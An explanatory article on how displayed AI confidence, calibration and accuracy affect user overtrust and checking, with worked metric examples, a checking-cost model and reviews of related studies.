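# Displayed AI confidence and user overtrust as accuracy rises

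## Accuracy, calibration and overtrust explained

Overtrust in an AI system is the belief that the system is more reliable than it is. It can arise with very good systems as well as poor ones. Suppose a tax adviser puts clients' questions to a chatbot that answers 95% of them correctly, always in the same confident tone. The wrong answers look just like the right ones. The adviser can check every answer, which uses up much of the time the chatbot saves, check a few more or less at random, or check none.

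A system's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, and its error rate is the share that are wrong. This chatbot has an accuracy of 95% and an error rate of 5%. If the developer releases a version that is right 97.5% of the time, the mistakes it still makes are its remaining errors. An escaped error is one that the user does not catch and that ends up in the finished work, in this case a client's tax return. Better accuracy does not guarantee fewer escaped errors. An adviser who catches 30 of 50 errors lets 20 through. If the new version makes only 25 errors but the adviser feels reassured and stops checking, all 25 get through.

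### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence display is anything that shows the user how likely an answer is to be right, whether a number, a label or a choice of words. Calibration is the agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers that a well-calibrated system gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system can have perfect calibration and no discrimination, though people easily confuse the two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. Because the confidence never varies, users can't tell from it which answers are wrong.

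Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, say everything from 90% to 100% in one bin and everything from 80% to 90% in the next. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. Then they average the gaps, giving more weight to the fuller bins:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

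Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, accₖ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and confₖ is their average confidence. A perfect score is zero. If a system puts 90% confidence on every answer and 75% of them are right, the ECE is 0.15. The result depends on the choice of bins. A worse problem, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, is that a developer can push the ECE towards zero simply by showing the system's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

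The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

An answer given at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means a system gets its best expected score by stating the true probabilities. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, divides the score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is how much the share of correct answers varies between levels of stated confidence. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so no display can change it.

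The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) presents it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Only the order matters, so a system that adds five points to every score keeps its AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for this reason, because the confidence that models report about their own answers is often on the wrong scale but can still rank them informatively.

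### Two calibrated displays

Suppose 950 of an AI's 1,000 answers are right. Display A shows 95% beside every answer. Display B shows 99% beside 900 answers, of which 891 are right, and 59% beside the other 100, of which 59 are right. Both displays are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero.

Suppose the user has time to check 100 answers, and a check always exposes an error. Display A gives no reason to check one answer over another, so the user checks 100 at random, finds about 5 of the 50 errors and misses about 45. Under display B, the user checks the 100 answers marked 59%, finds 41 errors and misses 9, all in answers marked 99%. To find 41 errors under display A, the user would have to check about 820 answers.

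Display A gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, while display B's is 0.88. Display B also has the better Brier score, 0.0331 against 0.0475. The whole gap in Brier score comes from resolution, because the two displays have equal calibration and uncertainty.

The reverse case is also possible. Display C sorts the answers into the same two groups as display B but shows 95% where B shows 59%. It is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.036, but it ranks the answers exactly as B does, so a user who checks the lowest scores first still finds 41 errors. Users may not do this, because the step from 99% to 95% is easy to overlook and someone who takes the 95% at face value expects five errors in that group. AUROC measures how well a user could separate correct from incorrect answers by attending to every small difference in the scores.

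| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 95% on all 1,000 | 99% on 900, 59% on 100 | 99% on 900, 95% on 100 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0331 | 0.0461 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Errors found in 100 checks | about 5 | 41 | 41, if the user starts with the lowest scores |
| Errors that escape | about 45 | 9 | 9, on the same condition |

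Calibration alone does not make a display useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, and they credit calibration with flagging a model's errors. Calibration as they define it does not flag errors, and display A is a counterexample. They do have a point, though, because calibrated numbers help users decide how much to check. A user of display B can work out that an answer marked 59% has a 41% chance of being wrong, and can decide whether checking it is worth the time. With only a ranking, a user knows which answers to check first but not when further checking stops being worthwhile.

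Some researchers count caught and escaped errors directly. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tests a system that clears some cases automatically and sends others to review. Its measures include the share of would-be errors caught for review and the share of wrong decisions that escape. By the first measure, 100 checks catch 10% of the errors under display A and 82% under display B.

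### The forms a display takes

A percentage is the only form that fits directly into the formulas for ECE and the Brier score. Labels of high, medium or low are coarser, and "high" has no calibration until someone sets the share of answers under it that should be right, though the label can still discriminate between right and wrong answers. Two readers may attach quite different probabilities to the same hedging words, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". A product might also highlight the doubtful sentences or figures within an answer, and researchers then have to judge correctness passage by passage. Direct, fluent prose also conveys confidence, even when nobody designed it to.

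Many answers come with no confidence display but still convey confidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that readers take plain statements without hedges as confident assertions. An unmarked answer therefore works much like an answer under display A, except that the user has to guess the number. Both convey uniform confidence, meaning the same or nearly the same confidence on every answer, whether through a number or through tone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense remark that a model that hedges on every response provides no useful signal either.

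A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, assigns a probability to each fragment of text it produces. These internal probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence expressed in the model's wording is poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Users see only the wording, which in many current models overstates how often the model is right.

### Trust, reliance and complacency

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it.

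Lee and See also apply the ideas of calibration and resolution to the user. A person's trust is well calibrated if it matches the system's capability, and it has good resolution if it closely follows differences in capability. Someone who sees display B and still treats every answer as 95% reliable has the right overall level of trust but no resolution. That person overtrusts the 100 doubtful answers, of which only 59 are right, and slightly undertrusts the other 900. A user can therefore overtrust a given answer even when their opinion of the system as a whole is accurate.

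Overreliance is accepting wrong AI output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output. (Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" more broadly, to include handing the AI a task that the person should have kept.) Overtrust makes overreliance more likely, but either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Similarly, the tax adviser may know that 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and still accept every answer, because checking would cost more than the errors do.

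Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

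The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The prevalence effect is the tendency of people searching for something to miss it more often when it is rare. Both differ from complacency, in which users hardly look for errors. Users with automation bias may see the contradicting evidence but still accept the automated output, while under the prevalence effect people try to find errors but still miss them.

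### How researchers measure reliance

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. To measure reliance, researchers choose advice that they know to be right or wrong, give it to participants and record whether the participants follow it. In the simplest design, the participant sees the task and the AI's recommendation together and gives one answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish four outcomes: the person accepts a right recommendation, accepts a wrong one, overrides a right one or overrides a wrong one. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they override.

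The accuracy of the final decisions is not a substitute for these rates. Suppose two people each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are right. One accepts everything and is right 95% of the time, with an overreliance rate of 100%. The other rejects 25 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 25 of the 950 right ones. This person is also right 95% of the time, but with an overreliance rate of 50% and an underreliance rate of 2.6%.

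A single answer leaves open whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A participant who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then let the participant revise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed, 20 used a design with more than one step. Schemmer and colleagues derive two ratios from such data:

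- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

One minus the first ratio is a rate of underreliance, and one minus the second is a rate of overreliance. This overreliance rate can differ from the one in the single-answer design even when participants behave identically. Suppose a participant starts with a wrong answer, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the participant keeps it. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case because the advice only confirmed what the participant already thought.

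Asking for a first answer also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first guess. Many real decisions include no independent first answer; for example, people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't have an answer of their own.

At 95% accuracy, a participant who works through 20 items sees one wrong answer on average. That is too few to reliably estimate how often each participant accepts wrong advice, so experimenters have a reason to add errors. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a classifier that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This makes overreliance much easier to measure, but it also means participants see far more errors than a user of a highly accurate system would.

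All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots, because a user may keep one paragraph of an answer, drop the next and ask again. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the user's draft with the final text to see how much of the AI's output the user kept, and recording whether users click on the sources.

### Three claims about more accurate systems

With these terms it is possible to state three claims about improving AI precisely enough to test them.

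One claim is that higher accuracy alone shifts errors to rarer and more harmful cases. Supporting it requires evidence of which errors remain and how much harm they do, not just a falling error rate. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as AI becomes more capable, because the output looks more convincing. But an error can be hard to detect and do little harm, so their argument would not settle the claim even if they are right.

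Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that training methods that raise accuracy can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. They attribute this partly to most benchmarks giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model never loses points by guessing. The cleanest test compares the same model before and after training, and it has to measure calibration and discrimination separately, because training could harm one without harming the other.

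The remaining claim is that users follow confidence signals even when the signals are wrong. To test this, experimenters have to change the signal and keep the answer the same. Otherwise they cannot tell whether users responded to the signal or to the quality of the answer.

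## Theory: how much checking pays as errors become rarer

Checking an AI's answer takes time, and so does dealing with an error that nobody caught. A user who knows how often the AI is wrong can weigh the two and work out how long to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses search theory to model this choice for a person looking for mistakes in a draft.

### The checking model

An output is wrong with probability q. The user checks it for V minutes, and if it contains an error, the user finds it with probability

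s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/k)

Here k is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. The formula holds if each further minute of checking has the same chance of finding the error, as it would for someone with no idea where the error is. With k = 5 minutes, five minutes of checking find 63% of errors and ten minutes find 86%.

An error that the user finds takes R minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs c minutes later on, often somebody else's minutes. The expected total is

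J(V) = V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c] = V + qR + q(c − R) × exp(−V/k)

The user chooses V to make J as small as possible. Its derivative is 1 − (q(c − R)/k) × exp(−V/k), and setting this to zero gives

V* = k × ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = k/(c − R)

If q is below q₀, the break-even error rate, the derivative is positive from the start, so even the first minute of checking is a net loss and the best V is zero.

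After V minutes of checking, the chance that the output still hides an error is q × exp(−V/k). If an error remains, one more minute has about a 1 in k chance of finding it, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The user should stop when another minute of checking saves only one minute on average, which happens when the chance of a hidden error has fallen to q₀. The starting error rate q affects how long it takes to reach q₀, but not q₀ itself.

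In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The total in the table adds the time spent on checking, on repairs and on undoing escaped errors later.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Outputs with an escaped error | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
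| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 14.4 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 9.5 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3.0 min |

### A better AI saves time first

When an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, its user spends eight fewer minutes checking each output, but just as many errors go uncaught. This is because the user of the less accurate AI starts with more errors and removes more of them. Quality improves only when the error rate drops below 0.85%, where the user stops checking and all remaining errors go uncaught.

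Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so halving the error rate saves about 3.5 minutes whether it goes from 10% to 5% or from 2% to 1%. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves 11.5 minutes. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% would save another 11.5 minutes if the stakes were high enough to put q₀ below 0.1%, but in this example the user of a 99% accurate AI already checks for less than a minute.

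Quality can improve sooner if errors become easier to find, for instance because the AI links each figure to its source. Halving k to 2.5 minutes halves both the break-even rate and the share of outputs with escaped errors. At a 10% error rate, checking time also drops, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, but at 1% it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because a check that was barely worth making is now clearly worth the time.

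Even at a constant escape rate, more errors escape in total if people use the time they save to produce more. If we count only checking and repairs, an output takes 13.3 minutes at a 10% error rate and 4.4 minutes at 2%. Someone who works the same hours with the more accurate AI therefore handles three times as many outputs, and three times as many errors escape. In a similar example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

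### The cost of overtrust

Now suppose the user believes that the error rate is q/m when it is really q. With m above 1, this is overtrust. The user checks for k × ln m minutes less than they should, and m times as many errors escape. Putting the shorter V into the formula for J gives the loss in total expected minutes per output:

Loss = k × (m − 1 − ln m)

If an AI has a 10% error rate but its user thinks the rate is 1%, then m = 10. The user checks each output for 0.8 minutes, and errors escape in 8.5% of outputs. Less checking and fewer repairs save 12.3 minutes, which a manager who measured only working time would record as a gain. But the extra escaped errors cause a loss of 45.8 minutes, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes per output.

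The formula also covers undertrust, with m below 1. A user who thinks the same AI is always wrong (m = 1/10) checks for 11.5 minutes too long but also catches more errors. The net loss is 7.0 minutes, about a fifth of the loss from overtrust by a factor of ten. The asymmetry is much weaker for small mistakes. A user who overestimates the error rate by a factor of two loses 1.0 minute, and one who underestimates it by the same factor loses 1.5.

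The loss formula applies only when q is above m × q₀, where the overtrusting user still checks a little. Below that, they check nothing and the loss is capped. At a 2% error rate, a user who believes it is 0.2% loses only 2.5 minutes per output, because there are fewer errors to miss. Overtrust by a given factor causes a smaller loss as the AI improves, and no loss once q is below q₀.

The factor may not stay the same, though. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and a user who had been checking for the right length of time decides that checking is no longer needed. Escaped errors more than double, from 0.85% of outputs to 2%. If each escaped error loses the user 600 minutes, the average total time per output, including checking, still falls from 18.3 minutes to 12, because the user no longer checks. If each one loses 6,000 minutes, the same decision raises the total from 30 minutes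 to 120. So a user who stops checking when an AI improves can end up worse off than before, depending on how much harm an escaped error does.

### What a confidence display is worth

The analysis so far assumes that the user knows only the AI's overall error rate. This is true for a user of display A, which marks every answer 95%, and that user should spend 8.9 minutes checking each answer. A user of display B should spend 0.8 minutes on each of the 900 answers marked 99% and 19.4 minutes on each of the 100 marked 59%, an average of 2.7 minutes per answer. With either display, 0.85% of answers contain an error that the user misses, but display B saves about 103 hours of checking over the 1,000 answers.

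As long as every group of answers has an error rate above q₀, the saving per answer is k times the difference between the logarithm of the average error rate and the average logarithm of the error rates. The saving is zero if all answers are equally likely to be wrong, and it grows as the display sorts answers into groups whose error rates differ more.

The user could instead use the saved time to catch more errors. Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*, studied how best to divide a fixed amount of searching among different places. *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) explains that the effort for each place should be proportional to the logarithm of a ratio, the target's probability there divided by a constant, which is chosen so that the efforts add up to the fixed total. If a user of display B follows this rule and takes as much time as the user of display A, errors escape in only 0.25% of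 answers.

An overconfident display can still be useful. Display C shows 95% confidence for the 100 doubtful answers, and a user who believes it spends 8.9 minutes checking them instead of 19.4.

| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average checking time per answer | 8.9 min | 2.7 min | 1.6 min |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 answers | 8.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Expected total cost per answer | 14.4 min | 8.2 min | 10.7 min |

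Display C lets more errors through than the perfectly calibrated display A, but its combined loss from errors and checking time is lower, because A's user spends so long checking answers that are almost certainly right. All three figures assume that the user believes the displayed confidence and responds to the difference between 95% and 99%.

### How well the assumptions hold

The user also has to know c, the time lost to an escaped error. V* depends on q and c only through the product q × (c − R), so the best checking time may not fall if the remaining errors are rarer but more harmful. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2% while c rises from 600 minutes to 3,000, the best checking time stays at about 12 minutes. A user who notices the better accuracy but not the higher stakes will check for 4.3 minutes and lose about 12 minutes per output on average. Underestimating c therefore does the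 same harm as overtrust, even when the user knows the AI's error rate exactly.

The user also has to care about c. If only 60 of the 600 minutes fall on the user, the user's own break-even rate is 5/50, or 10%. At a 5% error rate, this user has no selfish reason to check anything, and every error escapes. An employer could reward users for each error they find, but the reward would have to grow as the AI improves. A user who loses none of the later time will check only if the reward exceeds the repair time by more than k/q minutes, which is 50 minutes at a 10% error rate and 500 at 1%. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches the same conclusion in a different way. In their analysis, some organisations would sensibly choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people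 engaged.

A third assumption is that k stays the same as errors become rarer. People tend to miss rare things (the prevalence effect), and *Flow-by-Flow* argues that verifying highly accurate output may therefore take more effort. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and k doubles from 5 minutes to 10. The break-even rate also doubles, to 1.7%. The user should now check for less than two minutes, and errors escape in twice as many outputs as before the improvement, even though the user neither overtrusts the AI nor behaves irrationally. This assumption is probably the weakest point of the claim that escapes stay constant, because the prevalence effect would make k rise.

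The exponential detection formula is a convenient assumption. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for others, and solved Koopman's problem without it. A proofreader may spot the obvious mistakes in the first minute and then find very little. Lijo tried Weibull curves, which let the chance of finding an error per minute fall or rise as the search goes on. With these curves, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate changes as the AI improves. For any detection curve, though, an overtrusting user never checks for longer than a well-informed one and never lets fewer errors through.

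The formulas also assume that the user reads for the full V minutes even after finding an error. A user who stops at the first error lets through 0.84% at an error rate of 2%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%. With this user, slightly more errors escape as the AI improves.

An output may contain more than one error. If the user finds each one independently and their harms add up, the formula still works with q as the expected number of errors. It fails for AI agents that carry out a task in many steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it and a late check means redoing the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculated when the user should step in during such tasks. Its 48 participants finished 13.54% faster with these intermediate checks than when they checked only at the end.

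Finally, real users don't minimise J. They may check everything, check nothing or decide based on how the answer reads. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimates people's responses directly, without modelling the decision. In its fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI was confident, as a checking model would predict, but they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

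### Proving that an AI needs no checking

A user may stop checking once the true error rate q is below q₀, but someone first has to establish that it is. The chance that n audited outputs are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of q₀ or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when q = q₀, which takes about 3/q₀ audits with no errors. If q₀ is 0.85%, that is about 350 audits.

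The audits have to be thorough and cover the same kind of task. A 12-minute check misses about one error in twelve, so a clean record from ordinary checking is weaker evidence than it seems. Even an AI with an error rate of 0.5%, well below the threshold, would get through 352 audits without an error only about 17% of the time. Most users who stop checking have far less evidence than this, and once they stop, they no longer collect any.

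### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI that checks another AI's work. The drafts were short briefs, each with nine financial figures from company filings, and some contained one planted error. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the true figures one line at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error. With those values, a full check saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

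When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine lines or none. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three out of four reviews, and from 10% upwards it looked up all nine every time. The reviewer seems to have done the calculation in its instructions and acted on the result. It could have done slightly better with partial checks at low error rates, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

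In another part of the experiment, the true error rate was 30%, but Lijo told the AI reviewer that it was 3%. The reviewer then made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it was told the true rate, and the share of finished briefs containing a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. Using the stated time values, overtrust saved 21 minutes per brief and lost 135. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

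None of this is evidence about people. The study tested one AI reviewer whose instructions stated the costs, whereas a human reviewer is not told the costs and can get bored. The experiment also could not test the most surprising prediction, that escapes stay constant as the AI improves, because nine lookups always found the error and nothing escaped when the reviewer checked in full.

### Other formal models

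*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents the model closest to the checking model. In it, the worker also decides whether to use the AI at all, and the employer has more at stake than the worker does. In the main example, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. By delegating without checking, the worker lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points and loses 1.4 units as a result. A worker who is poor at checking will therefore delegate if doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. If the AI improves to 70%, this threshold drops to 0.7 units, so poor checkers who need between 0.7 and 1.4 units of effort also delegate. Their success rate falls from 75% to 70%, even though they know exactly how accurate the AI is.

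This can happen only while the AI is less reliable than the worker. Once the AI's reliability exceeds 75%, delegating the task raises the success rate even if the worker checks nothing. Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny change in ability can move a worker from doing the work by hand to delegating all of it. Lijo's user, by contrast, shortens the check gradually.

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), overtrust grows with the AI's ability. The worker overestimates how fast performance improves with scale, so the ratio of the true failure rate to the believed one rises as the AI gets better. With a moderate misjudgement, a worker might put a true failure rate of 10% at 3.2%, too low by a factor of about three, and a true rate of 1% at 0.1%, too low by a factor of ten. If the misjudgement is large enough, total output falls over some range as the AI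 improves, and can drop below what the worker would achieve alone. Undertrust slows the gains but never reverses them. The paradox has a limited range because a failed project in this model earns nothing but does no further harm, so it makes sense to stop checking while the AI still fails often. If setting up a project takes as long as the review needed to catch 63% of the AI's failures, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI succeeds half the time. Beyond that point overtrust does not reduce output. The model describes mediocre AI at low stakes better than it describes a 95% accurate chatbot used for tax returns.

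Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, ask whether AI advice can lower the quality of decisions even when people understand it perfectly. It can't if there are only two possibilities to tell apart. This is consistent with the checking model, in which a display with correct probabilities never raises the share of errors that escape. With three or more possibilities, advice can do harm, because it may make a doctor sure enough to skip a useful test or draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most. Quality can then fall at first as the advice becomes more informative and rise again later. Chen and colleagues leave the effort of checking out of their measure of quality. The doctor in their model is better off for having skipped the test, even though the patients may not be.

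People may also misuse advice by treating it as more independent than it is. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI whose evidence partly overlaps. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice. If they also give the AI full weight and already have more than half of its evidence, a weak AI makes their decisions worse than if they had worked alone.

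Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to data on people answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They estimated an overlap of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double counting was not a serious problem. The participants gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o's help they were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone would have been right 88.4%. The loss in this data came from undertrust, the less harmful mistake in Lijo's model.

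## Tests of models: which errors remain when accuracy rises

The checking model mostly treats errors as equally harmful and equally hard to find. Real errors differ, and people often worry that the few errors a highly accurate AI still makes are the bad ones. This worry combines the claims that the remaining errors fall more often on rare cases, that each does more harm, and that they are harder to notice. Any of these can be true without the others. A wrong founding year for a small museum concerns a rare topic and is hard to notice, but it seldom hurts anyone. Asthma is a common disease, but telling a person having a severe attack to see a doctor tomorrow could kill them.

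### How the mix of errors can change

Suppose users ask an AI 10,000 questions, of which 500 concern rare cases. An error does 1 unit of harm on a common question and 20 units on a rare one. The old model gets 10% of the common questions and 30% of the rare ones wrong. The new model gets 1% and 24% wrong.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 97.9% |
| Errors on common questions | 950 | 95 |
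| Errors on rare questions | 150 | 120 |
| Share of errors that are on rare questions | 14% | 56% |
| Average cost per error | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Total cost of errors | 3,950 | 2,495 |
| Cost of escaped errors if users catch 60% with both models | 1,580 | 998 |
| Cost of escaped errors if users catch 60% with the old model and 20% with the new | 1,580 | 1,996 |

The new model is better at both kinds of question, but more than half of its errors are now on rare ones, and its average error costs three times as much as before. The share of errors on rare questions and the average cost both rise whenever the error rate falls by a smaller proportion on rare questions than on common ones. Here it fell by 20% on rare questions and 90% on common ones. If it had fallen by 90% on both, rare questions would still account for 14% of the errors and the average cost would still be 3.6.

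The average error can therefore do more harm even as total harm falls. Total harm can rise only if the model gets worse at some kind of question and errors on those questions are harmful enough to outweigh any gains elsewhere. In this example, the error rate on rare questions would have to rise from 30% to more than 38.6% to outweigh the gain on common questions. Overall accuracy would still be about 97%, so someone who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem.

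The improved model can also lead to more harm if users check its answers less. The harm from missed errors rises if the share of errors users catch drops from 60% to below about 37%. Rare questions account for 96% of the new model's total harm, so the total depends almost entirely on how many errors users catch on those questions.

These catch rates are invented, but a similar problem appears in the checking model. With the values in Lijo's example, a user who knows only the overall error rate lets through about 85 errors with either AI. The number of those errors on rare questions rises from 12 with the old AI to 47 with the new one. This user is right about the AI's overall accuracy but can't tell which questions are risky.

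### The accuracy paradox

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that efforts to make language models more accurate can increase harm, which they call the "accuracy paradox". They are legal scholars, and their target is regulators who treat accuracy as the main remedy for made-up answers. They don't oppose improving it. The part of their argument that concerns overtrust has four premises:

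1. Users who see high overall accuracy conclude that each individual answer is reliable.
2. They therefore take answers at face value and check less.
3. The errors that remain are subtle, partly because fluent and confident wording hides the model's uncertainty.
4. These errors are consequential, especially in fields such as law and medicine.

They conclude that the risk is greater when an error does appear, and they think that even a 0.1% or 0.2% error rate would be a serious problem in a high-risk field.

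The inference in premise 1 is often reasonable, because a model's overall accuracy is the best available estimate of whether an answer is correct for a user who knows nothing else about it. But it is a poor estimate for rare questions, and an upgrade can make it worse. In the worked example, the old model's error rate on rare questions is 2.7 times its overall error rate, while the new model's is 11 times. A user who generalises from overall accuracy will overtrust the new model's answers to rare questions more than the old model's, even though those answers have improved.

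Premise 2 agrees with the checking model, but only experiments on people can measure how far catch rates fall. For premises 3 and 4, Li and colleagues rely mainly on reasoning and on cases, such as one in which ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper report. Such cases show that errors can do harm, but only a comparison between models can show whether the errors of accurate models are subtler or worse than those of inaccurate ones.

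The conclusion is also about harm per error, not total harm. In the worked example, average harm per error after users have checked rises from 1.4 units to 9.3 if the catch rate drops to 20%. If the catch rate stays at 60%, the average still rises, to 4.6 units, but total harm falls by more than a third. To show that greater accuracy makes people worse off, the argument would also need a premise about how much harm the avoided errors would have done.

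### Obscure facts and rare diseases

Research on earlier models cast doubt on whether errors become limited to difficult questions as accuracy rises. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models within several families as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the larger, more instructable models had no range of easy questions on which a user could safely stop checking.

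Newer models come closer to having one, at least for factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Questions in the harder tiers cover facts like the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. GPT-5.5 averaged 82.6% across the tiers. It scored 67.4% in tier 6, and no model scored more than about 28% in tier 7. These two tiers therefore account for at least 85% of the points GPT-5.5 lost, and it lost no more than about 3.5% of the points in the five easier tiers.

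Part of this apparently strong support for the claim that remaining errors fall on rare cases comes from the test's design. Li sorted the questions into tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them, so the last tier consists largely of questions that the strongest reference model got wrong. Comparing a newer model's gains across tiers is more informative. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the score in tier 6 rose from 43.9% to 67.4%, which reduced the lost points in that tier by 42%, compared with 28% for the whole test. Tier 6 therefore made up a smaller share of GPT-5.5's lost points (27%) than of GPT-5's (33%), the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

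Tests of longer answers differ on how much less accurate models are about obscure subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of texts that models wrote about well-known and obscure subjects. GPT-5 did better than the smaller models at every level of popularity, but it scored 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found a much smaller gap for GPT-5.4, with 79% of its statements correct for the most popular subjects and 76% for the least popular. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 gave less information about obscure subjects, covering 24% of the reference facts about them compared with 39% for popular ones. Leaving out facts it would have got wrong would reduce its errors but make its answers less complete. The weaker DeepSeek V3.2 also covered less about obscure subjects, but its accuracy still dropped from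 63% to 51%.

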